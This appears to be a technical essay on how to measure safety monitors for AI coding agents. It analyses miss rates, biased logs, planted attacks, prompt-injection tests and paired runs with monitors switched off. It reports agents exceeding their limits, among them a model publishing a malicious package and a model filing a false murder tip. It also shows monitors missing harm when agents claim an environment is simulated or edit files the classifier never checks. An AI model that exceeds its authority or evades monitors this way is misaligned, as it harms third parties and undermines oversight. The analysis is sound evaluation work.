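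Counts of denials can also be misleading because they include false alarms. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, however, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial, so sessions of that length would produce about the same figure even if they contained nothing dangerous. One Gusto engineer says the denials he got made sense, which is better evidence than the 10%, though it comes from one person.

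OpenAI's 99.1% is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved, so the reviewer denied about 9 in every 1,000. If all 9 were harmless, the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, and if all 9 were dangerous, it is zero. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.9%, at least for requests like these. The figure doesn't measure misses, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, while one that correctly denied ten harmful requests in a thousand would score 99%.

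Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. They evidently object more when they stop to read, so approvals would be better labels if users gave them more thought. A rejected plan could be a more useful label than an approved command, although a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

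### Sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval on customers' work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

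These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic's post doesn't say how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline caught every seriously harmful one. Both of the following cases would produce the published percentages:

| | Manual: harmful / flagged | Auto mode: harmful / flagged | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 63 / 1,000 | 63 / 2,625 | None |
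| Case B | 126 / 2,000 | 24 / 1,000 | Manual sessions are harmful 5 times as often |

Case A could arise if the pipeline flags attempts. It would then flag sessions in which auto mode refused several dangerous commands, even though no harm occurred, and these sessions would dilute the auto mode group. Case B could arise if the pipeline mostly flags damage. Sessions in which auto mode prevented damage would then go unflagged and drop out of the comparison, which would hide part of auto mode's benefit.

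The pipeline may also miss more of the harm in auto mode sessions than in other sessions. A Claude model has already missed any harm that remains in an auto mode session. If the pipeline uses a similar model, it will tend to miss the same actions, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

Customers in those months also chose their own mode, presumably to suit the task. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode whenever a session involves production systems, and a Nuro engineer who does so when the agent reviews colleagues' code. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. But in auto mode the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong.

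Anthropic could avoid this self-selection by using the change of default on August 14. It could compare random samples of sessions from just before and just after that date, in accounts that had never set a mode and with the same agent model in both samples. Serious harm is rare in unflagged sessions, so the samples would have to be very large.

### When a model writes the labels

A model graded the flagged sessions, and a grader that treats the two groups differently can create or reverse a gap. Schultzberg works through an example with a model that judges a product's answers. The old version answers well 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The judge recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both:

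- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A true gain of 2 points becomes an apparent loss of 0.25. Judging more answers makes the wrong result more precise.

When harm is rare, a grader's false positives matter more than its sensitivity. Suppose 2.4% of flagged sessions contain serious unintended harm in both modes, and the grader finds all of it. If it also mislabels 4% of the harmless manual sessions and none of the harmless auto mode ones, the measured rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, which matches the published gap. The grader's error rate could differ between modes because a transcript can reveal the mode. For example, a refusal followed by a safer command might well make the grader less likely to label the rest of the session harmful. There is no particular reason to think the whole gap arose this way, but the published figures can't rule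 it out.

Schultzberg's remedy is to have people label samples from both groups. If reviewers read 300 flagged sessions from each mode, they could measure a four-point difference in the grader's false positives with a standard error of about one point. The labeling would take a small team perhaps a few weeks and make the comparison much more convincing.

A grader's labels also depend on what it reads. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later ran an offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the record of this incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent repeatedly wrote in its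 reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. If Anthropic had used the original verdicts as labels, the next monitor would have learned that almost everything in this incident was acceptable.

In another incident, by contrast, the offline monitor caught the problem mainly because the agent noticed the harm and described it. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Hiding the agent's reasoning from a monitor can therefore help or hurt, and an operator who tests only with the reasoning or only without it won't know which.

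### Corrections from users, scans and outsiders

When the monitor in Codex blocks an action the user wanted, the user can select it from a list of recent denials and approve it for a single retry. The monitor then judges the action again, taking the approval into account, and may still refuse. Trębacz and colleagues track these overrides, along with approval rates and the commands that come up for review most often. If an approved retry runs, its outcome provides a label for an action that scored above the blocking threshold, but users choose which actions get these labels.

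Overrides undercount false alarms because users have little reason to look into a denial when the agent finds another way, as it did after 4 of the 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot. If all 7 were mistakes and users overrode 2 of the 3 they were asked about, the log would show only 2 false alarms. Overrides also provide no labels for dangerous actions that the monitor allowed.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, such as an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists offline monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes and reports from external users as other ways of finding incidents. On August 31, 2026, the company described extending offline monitoring to most internal use of agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also introduces a classifier that blocks attempts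 to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A person can therefore review every block, but because the task ends, there is no record of what the agent would have tried next.

Searching old transcripts can find harm that nobody noticed at the time, if the search includes the transcripts where it happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which it came across in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. That set contained the fourth incident, from January.

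Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to Claude for review. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the designers already knew what the four looked like.

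These incidents are unusual because auto mode hadn't filtered them, since Anthropic doesn't use it in security tests. Anthropic later scored three of them with auto mode. It would have denied 66% of the agent's actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in one involving Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% in one involving an internal research model. These percentages don't measure recall, because many steps in an attack are harmless on their own. The 7% is still worrying. Anthropic suggests that the session looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

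Outside testers can find what a company's own checks miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. It had the full record of its own runs, so it could count them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or a fee that protected some data, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. Several of these actions look ordinary on their own, so the affected websites' operators may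 not notice anything wrong.

In one case, Claude filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Claude as writing that it might have information about the case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that police heard about the tip from Anthropic on October 7. An operator that relied on complaints might never have found out about it.

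### A circle through prompts and test sets

The theory of retraining concerns models that learn from their own logs, but Auto mode and Auto-review run largely on written instructions, so a filtered log can also influence them through what people write. Auto mode's instructions contain more than twenty blocking rules and a list of exceptions, and Anthropic tuned Auto mode to the kinds of mistakes seen in internal testing. A kind of harm that never reached the incident log is less likely to get a rule. OpenAI's documentation suggests that users ask Codex to analyze past sessions before they change the reviewer's policy. Those sessions show which denials were annoying much more clearly than which approvals were mistakes, so users who do this will probably loosen the policy more often than tighten it.

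Test sets can have the same bias. Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode on the same 52 dangerous actions it used to report the miss rate, and it also used them to compare different inputs for the classifier. Choosing the version that scores best on a test set and then reporting that score makes the version look better than it is. If five versions each miss 20% of dangerous actions, the best of them would have a measured miss rate of about 14% on 52 independent cases by chance. The effect is likely to be smaller in practice, since versions of one prompt tend to fail on the same cases.

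Anthropic plans to enlarge this test set, but it could end up testing auto mode mostly on actions that auto mode has already caught. The original cases came partly from employees who refused an action. Auto mode is now the default for the company's internal use of Claude Code, so employees see far fewer prompts that they could refuse, and the most plentiful new examples will be actions that auto mode blocked. For example, Anthropic lists among the incidents that auto mode prevented an agent's attempt to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. If the team added 48 such cases to the original 52, the same classifier's miss rate would appear to fall from 17% (9 of 52) to 9% (9 of 100). If the team records who or what caught each case, it can leave out auto mode's own catches when it measures auto mode.

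## Testing monitors with planted and synthetic cases

A test set built from real incidents contains only the incidents that somebody or something noticed. Testers can avoid this bias by writing the harmful actions themselves. They know a planted case is harmful before any monitor scores it, so they can count misses directly without running the action. But this measures misses only for the harms that somebody thought to write.

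### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test that compared auto mode's classifier with people. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who used a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if they did. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

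Anthropic reports 800 commands that only the classifier stopped and 6 that only the tester stopped. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, so they would have added little as a second check.

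These numbers also show how misleading a filtered record would be. If Anthropic had known only about the dangerous commands that a tester refused, the classifier's miss rate would have appeared to be 4%, because it blocked 137 of those 143. The actual rate was 11%. People evidently tend to notice the same commands that the classifier does. Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions came partly from employees who refused them, so this is some evidence that the 17% miss rate on that set is too low. The evidence is weak, because employees know their own projects and may catch things that a hired tester wouldn't.

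The comparison is probably unfair to people, since the testers had no work of their own to lose. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that fatigue also played a part. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands the study used. If the vendor reused a few dozen commands across the 1,053 testers, the 89% is based on only a few dozen classifier decisions and is less precise than it looks.

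### Attacks that the developer hasn't seen

A developer can fix planted cases one by one without fixing the weakness behind them. Suppose a tester finds that a monitor lets an agent post a secret key to one file-sharing site. A rule that names the site would fix that case but no others. To find out whether a fix works on other cases, testers use a held-out set that the developer never sees.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, did this for auto mode in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and sent Anthropic a set of successful ones, with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo tested it again on held-out attacks. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.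 Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, and there is no separate figure for the held-out ones. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks too, it now misses about 8% of them, made up of half the attacks it originally missed and 2% of those it originally caught. Most of the improvement would then have carried over to new attacks. But the same testers wrote both sets, so the held-out attacks are unlikely to include a kind of harm the testers never thought of.

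Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes that scoring is difficult because a monitor can step in either when the agent introduces a risky change or later, when the agent executes or publishes it. If the agent writes a script that leaks customer data and tries to run it an hour later, a monitor that blocks only the second step prevents the leak, but a tester who scores only the first step would record a miss.

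Counting a block anywhere in the session as a catch creates the opposite problem, because false alarms improve the score. Under this rule, a reviewer that denied 1% of all requests at random would be credited with catching about 40% of harmful sessions with 50 requests each. Trębacz and colleagues use the rule for one benchmark, on which Auto-review caught 96.1% of cases.

### Generated test sets

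Developers also generate test cases in bulk because real ones are scarce. OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few possibly dangerous situations, so Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic cases in which an agent transfers data nobody meant to share, weakens security or does something irreversible. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, many of them disguised, and auto mode missed 5.7%.

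The monitor missed 57 of 1,000 cases (5.7%), which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 7%, much narrower than the 9% to 30% interval for the 52 real actions. But all 1,000 cases involve one kind of harm, which is often recognizable from the command itself, while many of the real mistakes depended on what the user had agreed to.

A planted attack on an agent tests the monitor only if the agent falls for it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which malicious instructions were hidden in material the agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This drop is better evidence that a monitor helps, although the sandbox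 that Auto-review works with may account for part of it.

### When the label depends on a model after all

Generated cases don't always turn out as their designers intended. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say it allowed most of the missed cases because these weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed, so some may not be real misses. But if researchers relabel only the cases that a monitor allowed, its decisions influence the labels again, and the relabeling can raise its measured recall but not lower it.

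Many developers use a model to filter out badly written cases, but this can also hide the monitor's misses. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter that looks for the same things as the monitor will discard the cases that both fail to recognize. Suppose a monitor catches 800 of 1,000 planted cases, and the filter has thrown out 150 of the other 200 as harmless. The monitor's recall would appear to be 800 / 850, or 94%, instead of 80%. Storf and colleagues tell their filter what each case was meant to contain, so it only has to confirm that the harm is there.

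Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) recommends the same remedy. It also recommends using far more computing power to label cases than a deployed monitor could use. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research planted failures in real coding sessions and had several models, told what was planted, agree on how severe each failure was. Staff checked 100 cases by hand, and the labels matched their judgment in 99. The company still warns that its test rewards agreement with other models. Severity scores from two Claude models had a correlation of 0.93, higher than any model's correlation with the labels, which suggests that the two models share some mistakes.

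Past monitoring can also influence which cases testers write. Apollo chooses what to plant from a library of more than 40 failure descriptions. The library is based partly on real incidents and partly on theoretical concerns, so a harm that nobody has noticed can enter it only if somebody imagines it.

### An 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. They planted difficult situations and let the agent choose its own actions. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel an old job on a system where jobs that must be kept have similar names. A fixed rule determines which jobs the request covers, and any action that affects another job is unsafe. The agent attempted 253 actions that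 would change something, 142 of them unsafe:

| | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that never reached the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All unsafe actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside a project. In AmPermBench, some of these files list jobs or stored objects, and deleting an entry counts as deleting the job or object itself. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file instead. A better classifier would not have caught any of these 51 edits. Such edits are probably rarer in ordinary programming, though Ji and colleagues note that some teams manage servers and data through project files. Anthropic's August list of improvements to auto mode doesn't include checking them.

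Even without the file edits, 70% is far above Anthropic's 17%. Both figures can be right because a miss rate is an average over a particular set of cases. For example, a classifier might miss 10% of actions that plainly exceed the request and 70% of actions where permitted and forbidden targets look alike. Its miss rate would be about 17% on a test set in which 12% of the cases are the harder kind, and 70% on a set with only those cases. Ji and colleagues also say that the rates aren't comparable, since their test deliberately targeted the boundary of what the user had authorized. Both results suggest that the classifier misjudges what the user has agreed to.

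The classifier also raised false alarms far more often on the difficult cases, blocking 32% of the safe actions it judged, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's internal traffic. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without permission checks, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be chance.

The study used one agent model, ran each request once and tested auto mode as it was in April 2026. A Claude model labeled whether each action broke the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But if the same share of all 253 labels were wrong, about 30 would be wrong, and correcting them could change the miss rate more.

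### Writing the examples that the log lacks

Synthetic cases can also serve as training data. If the old monitor blocked every upload of a secret key, a developer can have a language model write several hundred such uploads for the next monitor to learn from. Researchers have measured how much accuracy a monitor loses when trained on synthetic cases, mostly using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

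McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test conversations were mostly natural. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used significantly improved the probe. The synthetic examples still helped when the researchers had 256 real ones.

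Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes trained on up to 590 synthetic examples with probes trained on the test datasets themselves. Four language models wrote the examples, either from a general description of the concept or with details of the conversations in the test. The scores are areas under the ROC curve:

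| What the probe detects | General description | With details of the test | Trained on test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Reply that could harm someone | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | At least 0.98 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

For the first two concepts, adding more examples of the same sort barely helped after the first few hundred. Checkervarty also removed all synthetic examples of the kind of conversation being tested. The remaining examples still produced 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for instruction-following. Judging whether an agent has stayed within a user's request seems closer to instruction-following, so synthetic examples of key uploads may not do much to help a monitor detect careless deletions.

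Examples from another source can even make a probe worse. In one experiment from *Testing few shot coup probes*, a probe trained on five harmful and five harmless responses from the monitored model beat one trained on five harmful responses from that model, 308 harmful responses it had not written and 313 harmless ones. Both probes read only the first five tokens (word fragments) of each response. A probe that averaged over the whole response could achieve a perfect score without any harmful examples from the monitored model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that adding generated examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but that adding too many made the probes worse.

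These experiments used text datasets, not an agent's commands, so the loss may differ for a coding monitor. An operator can also start from some real examples, namely the blocked commands that reviewers judged harmful. But synthetic examples are most needed for the harms that the old monitor missed, which the operator knows least about.

Some developers generate training data from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes both what to block and which similar uses to allow. Its developers finalize it before they generate any examples, so an earlier monitor's decisions can't directly affect the labels. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding rules about harmless topics made a classifier over 40% more robust. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier version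 had tended to refuse. An operator can find such categories in a log of blocks and complaints, but would need audits or new attacks to find missing harmful categories.

Storf and colleagues found little sign that selecting monitors on synthetic data, rather than data from the test environments, hurt performance. They defined scheming as an AI system deceiving people about its actions while pursuing goals those people wouldn't want. Models generated 2,000 sessions from this definition, which the researchers used to choose instructions for a language model acting as monitor. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 sessions in which agents ran real code. The score was average recall at false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%, where random guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors chosen by simple selection scored 0.853 and 0.866, while one tuned on sessions from the test environments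 scored only 0.81. Further tuning on synthetic sessions mostly brought no improvement or made the monitors worse.

These results may differ from the probe results because a language model already encodes a good deal of information about sabotage, whereas a probe has to be trained to make the distinction from its examples. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the harmful sessions came from agents that had been told to misbehave, and Storf and colleagues excluded the 49% of assigned sabotage attempts that failed. A false-alarm rate of 20% is also far too high for a monitor that blocks actions. In the example of 100,000 proposals, such a monitor would block 19,800 by mistake.

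### From planted misses to real harm

Anthropic warns against treating the 7% from Apollo's attacks as the miss rate on real traffic. To estimate how much harm a monitor lets through, an operator also needs to know how often the agent attempts each kind of harm:

harms let through = sum over all kinds of (attempts × miss rate)

Suppose a tester plants 900 secret uploads and 100 careless deletions, and the monitor misses 5% of the uploads and 70% of the deletions. Its miss rate on the whole set is 11.5%. That result is compatible with very different amounts of harm per million real actions:

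| Uploads attempted | Deletions attempted | Harms let through | Real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5% |
| 900 | 100 | 115 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 63.5 | 63.5% |

Any kind of harm that the tester didn't plant would add to these totals.

Searching real sessions could show how common each kind is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes using model judges to search 8,600 transcripts for agents that exaggerate their success and agents that weaken monitoring or review. The resulting counts depend on how many cases the judges miss.

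An operator can also work backwards from confirmed blocks. If reviewers find 800 harmful actions among the blocks and the monitor catches 80% of planted cases, the agent attempted about 800 / 0.8 = 1,000 harmful actions, and the monitor missed about 200. This assumes that planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. If they are easier and the monitor catches 95% of them, the estimate falls to 42 misses. The operator should do the calculation separately for each kind of harm, because recall can differ so much between them. The calculation doesn't work for harms that the monitor never blocks. For the file edits that auto mode doesn't check, for example, the number of blocks would be zero however many harmful edits agents made.

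## Replaying agents with the monitor switched off

A planted case tests a monitor on a harm that somebody thought to write. A developer can find out which harms an agent causes on its own, and how many of them the monitor prevents, by running the agent on the same task with and without the monitor. A lender can't do this with a loan applicant, who either gets the loan or doesn't, but a developer can copy the model, request and files that an agent starts from. If the runs take place in a container, an isolated environment with invented data and no route to real systems, deleting a database does no real damage.

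### Two runs from the same start

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks with the monitor scoring every action but blocking none, so the outcome of every run is known. The agent does harm in 100 runs, and in 80 of those the harmful action scored above the monitor's threshold, so the miss rate on these tasks is 20%. The developer then repeats the tasks with blocking switched on, and the agent does harm in 35 runs. The monitor flagged the harm in 80 runs but prevented it in only 65, because in the other 15 the agent found another way to do the same damage after the block. The developer needs the scores from the first set of runs to choose a threshold, but only the second set shows how much harm the monitor would prevent once deployed.

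Comparing runs of the same task with the monitor on and off also shows which tasks fail only when it is on. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests a collision guard on four agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Depending on the agent, the guard turned 173 to 601 failures into successes and 18 to 62 successes into failures, but the overall success rates show only the net gain.

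The two runs can also start in the middle of a task. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied coding agents' runs at chosen points by re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh container, then let each copy continue differently. The rebuilt environment matched the original in 707 of 708 cases. An operator could do this at each block, letting the command run in one copy and refusing it in the other. In the running example of 100,000 proposals, copying the run at a random 200 of the 2,000 blocks would put the number of harmful proposals among those blocked at 800, give or take about 66. But rebuilding a user's machine is much harder than rebuilding a benchmark task, particularly if the agent was using live services.

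### Differences that arise by chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can end differently even if nothing has changed. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of doing harm on a certain task, and the monitor has no effect. If we run the task in pairs, once with the monitor and once without, the agent will do harm only in the run without the monitor in 21% of pairs, and the monitor will seem to have prevented it. The monitor will seem to have caused harm in another 21%, where the agent does harm only in the run with the monitor.

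In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. The variation persisted at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the most likely next word. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. As *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) points out, one run doesn't show whether a success would recur, and the same must be true of a harm.

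The noise between runs is sometimes smaller. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points when two agents repeated a whole benchmark three times. Scores varied almost as much when a model graded the same transcripts three times, so a developer who uses a model as judge should also repeat the grading.

A good way to measure the noise is to add a third run identical to the first. In Gonuguntla's experiment, an agent is switched to a different language model partway through a task, and each switched copy has a control copy that continues with the original model. After an early switch, the next command differed in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% of the controls. For a monitor, the control would be a second run with the monitor off.

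### When an old log is enough

New runs cost money, so developers prefer to score a new monitor on runs they have already recorded. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, argue that this is valid for a guard that can only stop a task, because the guard would have left the recorded run unchanged until its first alarm and then ended it. They recorded unguarded runs of 144 tasks and tested each stop-only guard on the recordings. They ran two other guards live because one makes the agent choose again and the other, SafeMCP itself, removes dangerous tools before the agent chooses.

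The argument requires recordings of unguarded runs, so a filtered log isn't enough. It also requires the first alarm to come before the damage. The safety score that Wang and colleagues use counts the risky runs that a guard never flagged, so as written it would not count a run flagged too late as a miss. A recording also can't show what the user would do after the guard stopped the task, and the user might start it again.

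Most monitors of coding agents affect what the agent does next, because it learns of the refusal and tries something else. With the monitor switched off, everything recorded after the point where it would first have blocked an action comes from a run in which the agent was not refused. *OSGuard* tests its guard both on prepared single actions, where only the verdict matters, and in full tasks.

Gonuguntla measured how quickly a recorded run stops matching a new one after a switch of models. When the switch came early, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference. Predictions of the switch's results based on each model's old logs would have been wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run was a success. Five cases are few, and a refused command may disturb a run less than a new model does. Reweighting the logs doesn't solve the problem,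 because the weights become enormous over a long task, as they do with random release.

Logs of unguarded runs remain useful up to the point where the monitor would first block an action. Until then, guarded and unguarded runs differ only by chance, so a developer can use these logs to check how often a monitor's first block in a task is right.

### A gate that approved every shortcut in its log

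*The Unexpired Plan* (Zhao and Scherer, October 2026) shows how much a gate's log can differ from the result of a paired run, though its gate checks shortcuts in computation rather than harm. The study tested controllers that calculate a robot's movements with a large neural network. An accelerator saves time by reusing parts of an earlier calculation, and the gate allows the reuse if certain stored values are close enough to fresh ones.

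With one such accelerator, success on ten simulated tasks fell from 97% to 6%. The gate's log contained 161,000 reuses, all certified, because the gate recorded a value only when it accepted a reuse. When Zhao and Scherer recorded the value on every call, they found that the gate accepted 53.8% of them. Even this corrected figure doesn't reveal the problem, since a gate that rejects nearly half of all reuses seems cautious. The collapse was visible only in comparison with unaccelerated runs from the same starting positions.

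Judging single actions more accurately wasn't enough either. Zhao and Scherer gave a gate the exact error that each shortcut would introduce, and success still fell by about 20 points because the small errors it accepted added up. Switching the accelerator off for the rest of the run after the first rejection reduced the loss to about one point, but it also removed almost all of the time saving. A safety monitor could have the same weakness if harm builds up over many steps that each look acceptable.

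They also compared two ways of choosing an accelerator on a simulated pushing task. The accelerator chosen by replaying recordings of the ordinary controller reduced success by 31.2 points, while the one chosen by letting each candidate control the robot reduced it by 9.4. In a recording, an accelerator's mistakes never affect what the robot encounters next.

### Forbidden calls in unguarded runs

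*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies paired runs to agents that handle customer requests for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Its guard, LeanGuard, checks each tool call against 45 formal rules instead of using a learned monitor. The rules require, for example, that the customer owns the order and that the agent has looked up its status. Five language models each worked through 278 tasks without the guard, with a guard that returns only a notice that the call didn't run, and with a guard that also returns the broken rule and a hint.

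| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Sankar and colleagues found the 33 forbidden calls, which came from 28 of 1,390 runs, by replaying the unguarded runs through the rules. The zeros in the guarded columns are guaranteed because the guard lets through only calls that satisfy the rules.

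The guard stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions. An operator who counted each one as a prevented violation would overestimate the guard's effect. Of the stopped calls, 551 were invalid requests, and none of the 312 invalid calls in the unguarded runs took effect. Agents also repeated their attempts. With bare denials, one model made 271 stopped calls in pursuit of 141 different actions. The figure of 33, however, is too low, because a replay can't establish whether the customer had agreed to a change, and 338 of the stopped calls were for changes the customer hadn't confirmed.

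Bare denials clearly reduced the share of tasks completed. The reduction with feedback could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two kinds of denial, so the evidence that feedback restores task success is weak. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that agents with feedback more often meet the missing requirement and then carry out the action properly. *ToolSafe* (2026), which tests a learned guard, also reports that agents were safer and did more useful work with richer feedback.

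Each model ran each task only once per condition, so chance differences between runs can look like effects of feedback. For example, the largest model completed 75.9% of tasks with bare denials and 71.2% with feedback. It solved 43 tasks only in the bare-denial condition, but in 35 of these the agent in the feedback condition never received a denial, so feedback can't explain those failures.

A second benchmark, which exposes agents to malicious instructions, allowed much closer pairing of guarded and unguarded runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same saved state, and the model always picked the most likely next word. In 82.8% of pairs, the transcripts were identical up to the first call the guard stopped. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because this version refused nearly all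 changes to data. Agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without the guard but failed them with it. The guard had intervened in all but 13 of these, so chance explains very little of the loss.

### A strict check that few attacks reached

Many monitors work in stages, and a developer who tests only the last stage can overestimate how well the whole monitor works. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines AttriGuard, a defense against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. AttriGuard works out what the agent would have done if outside text had less influence. Tool calls that match that behavior pass automatically, and others can go to a further review.

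The researchers wrote 24 pairs of actions, much like planted cases. In one example the user asks the agent to send money to Alice, and the unauthorized version sends it to Mallory instead. They put each version through the defense ten times:

| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 240 | 240 |
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the review | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
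| Blocked in total | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

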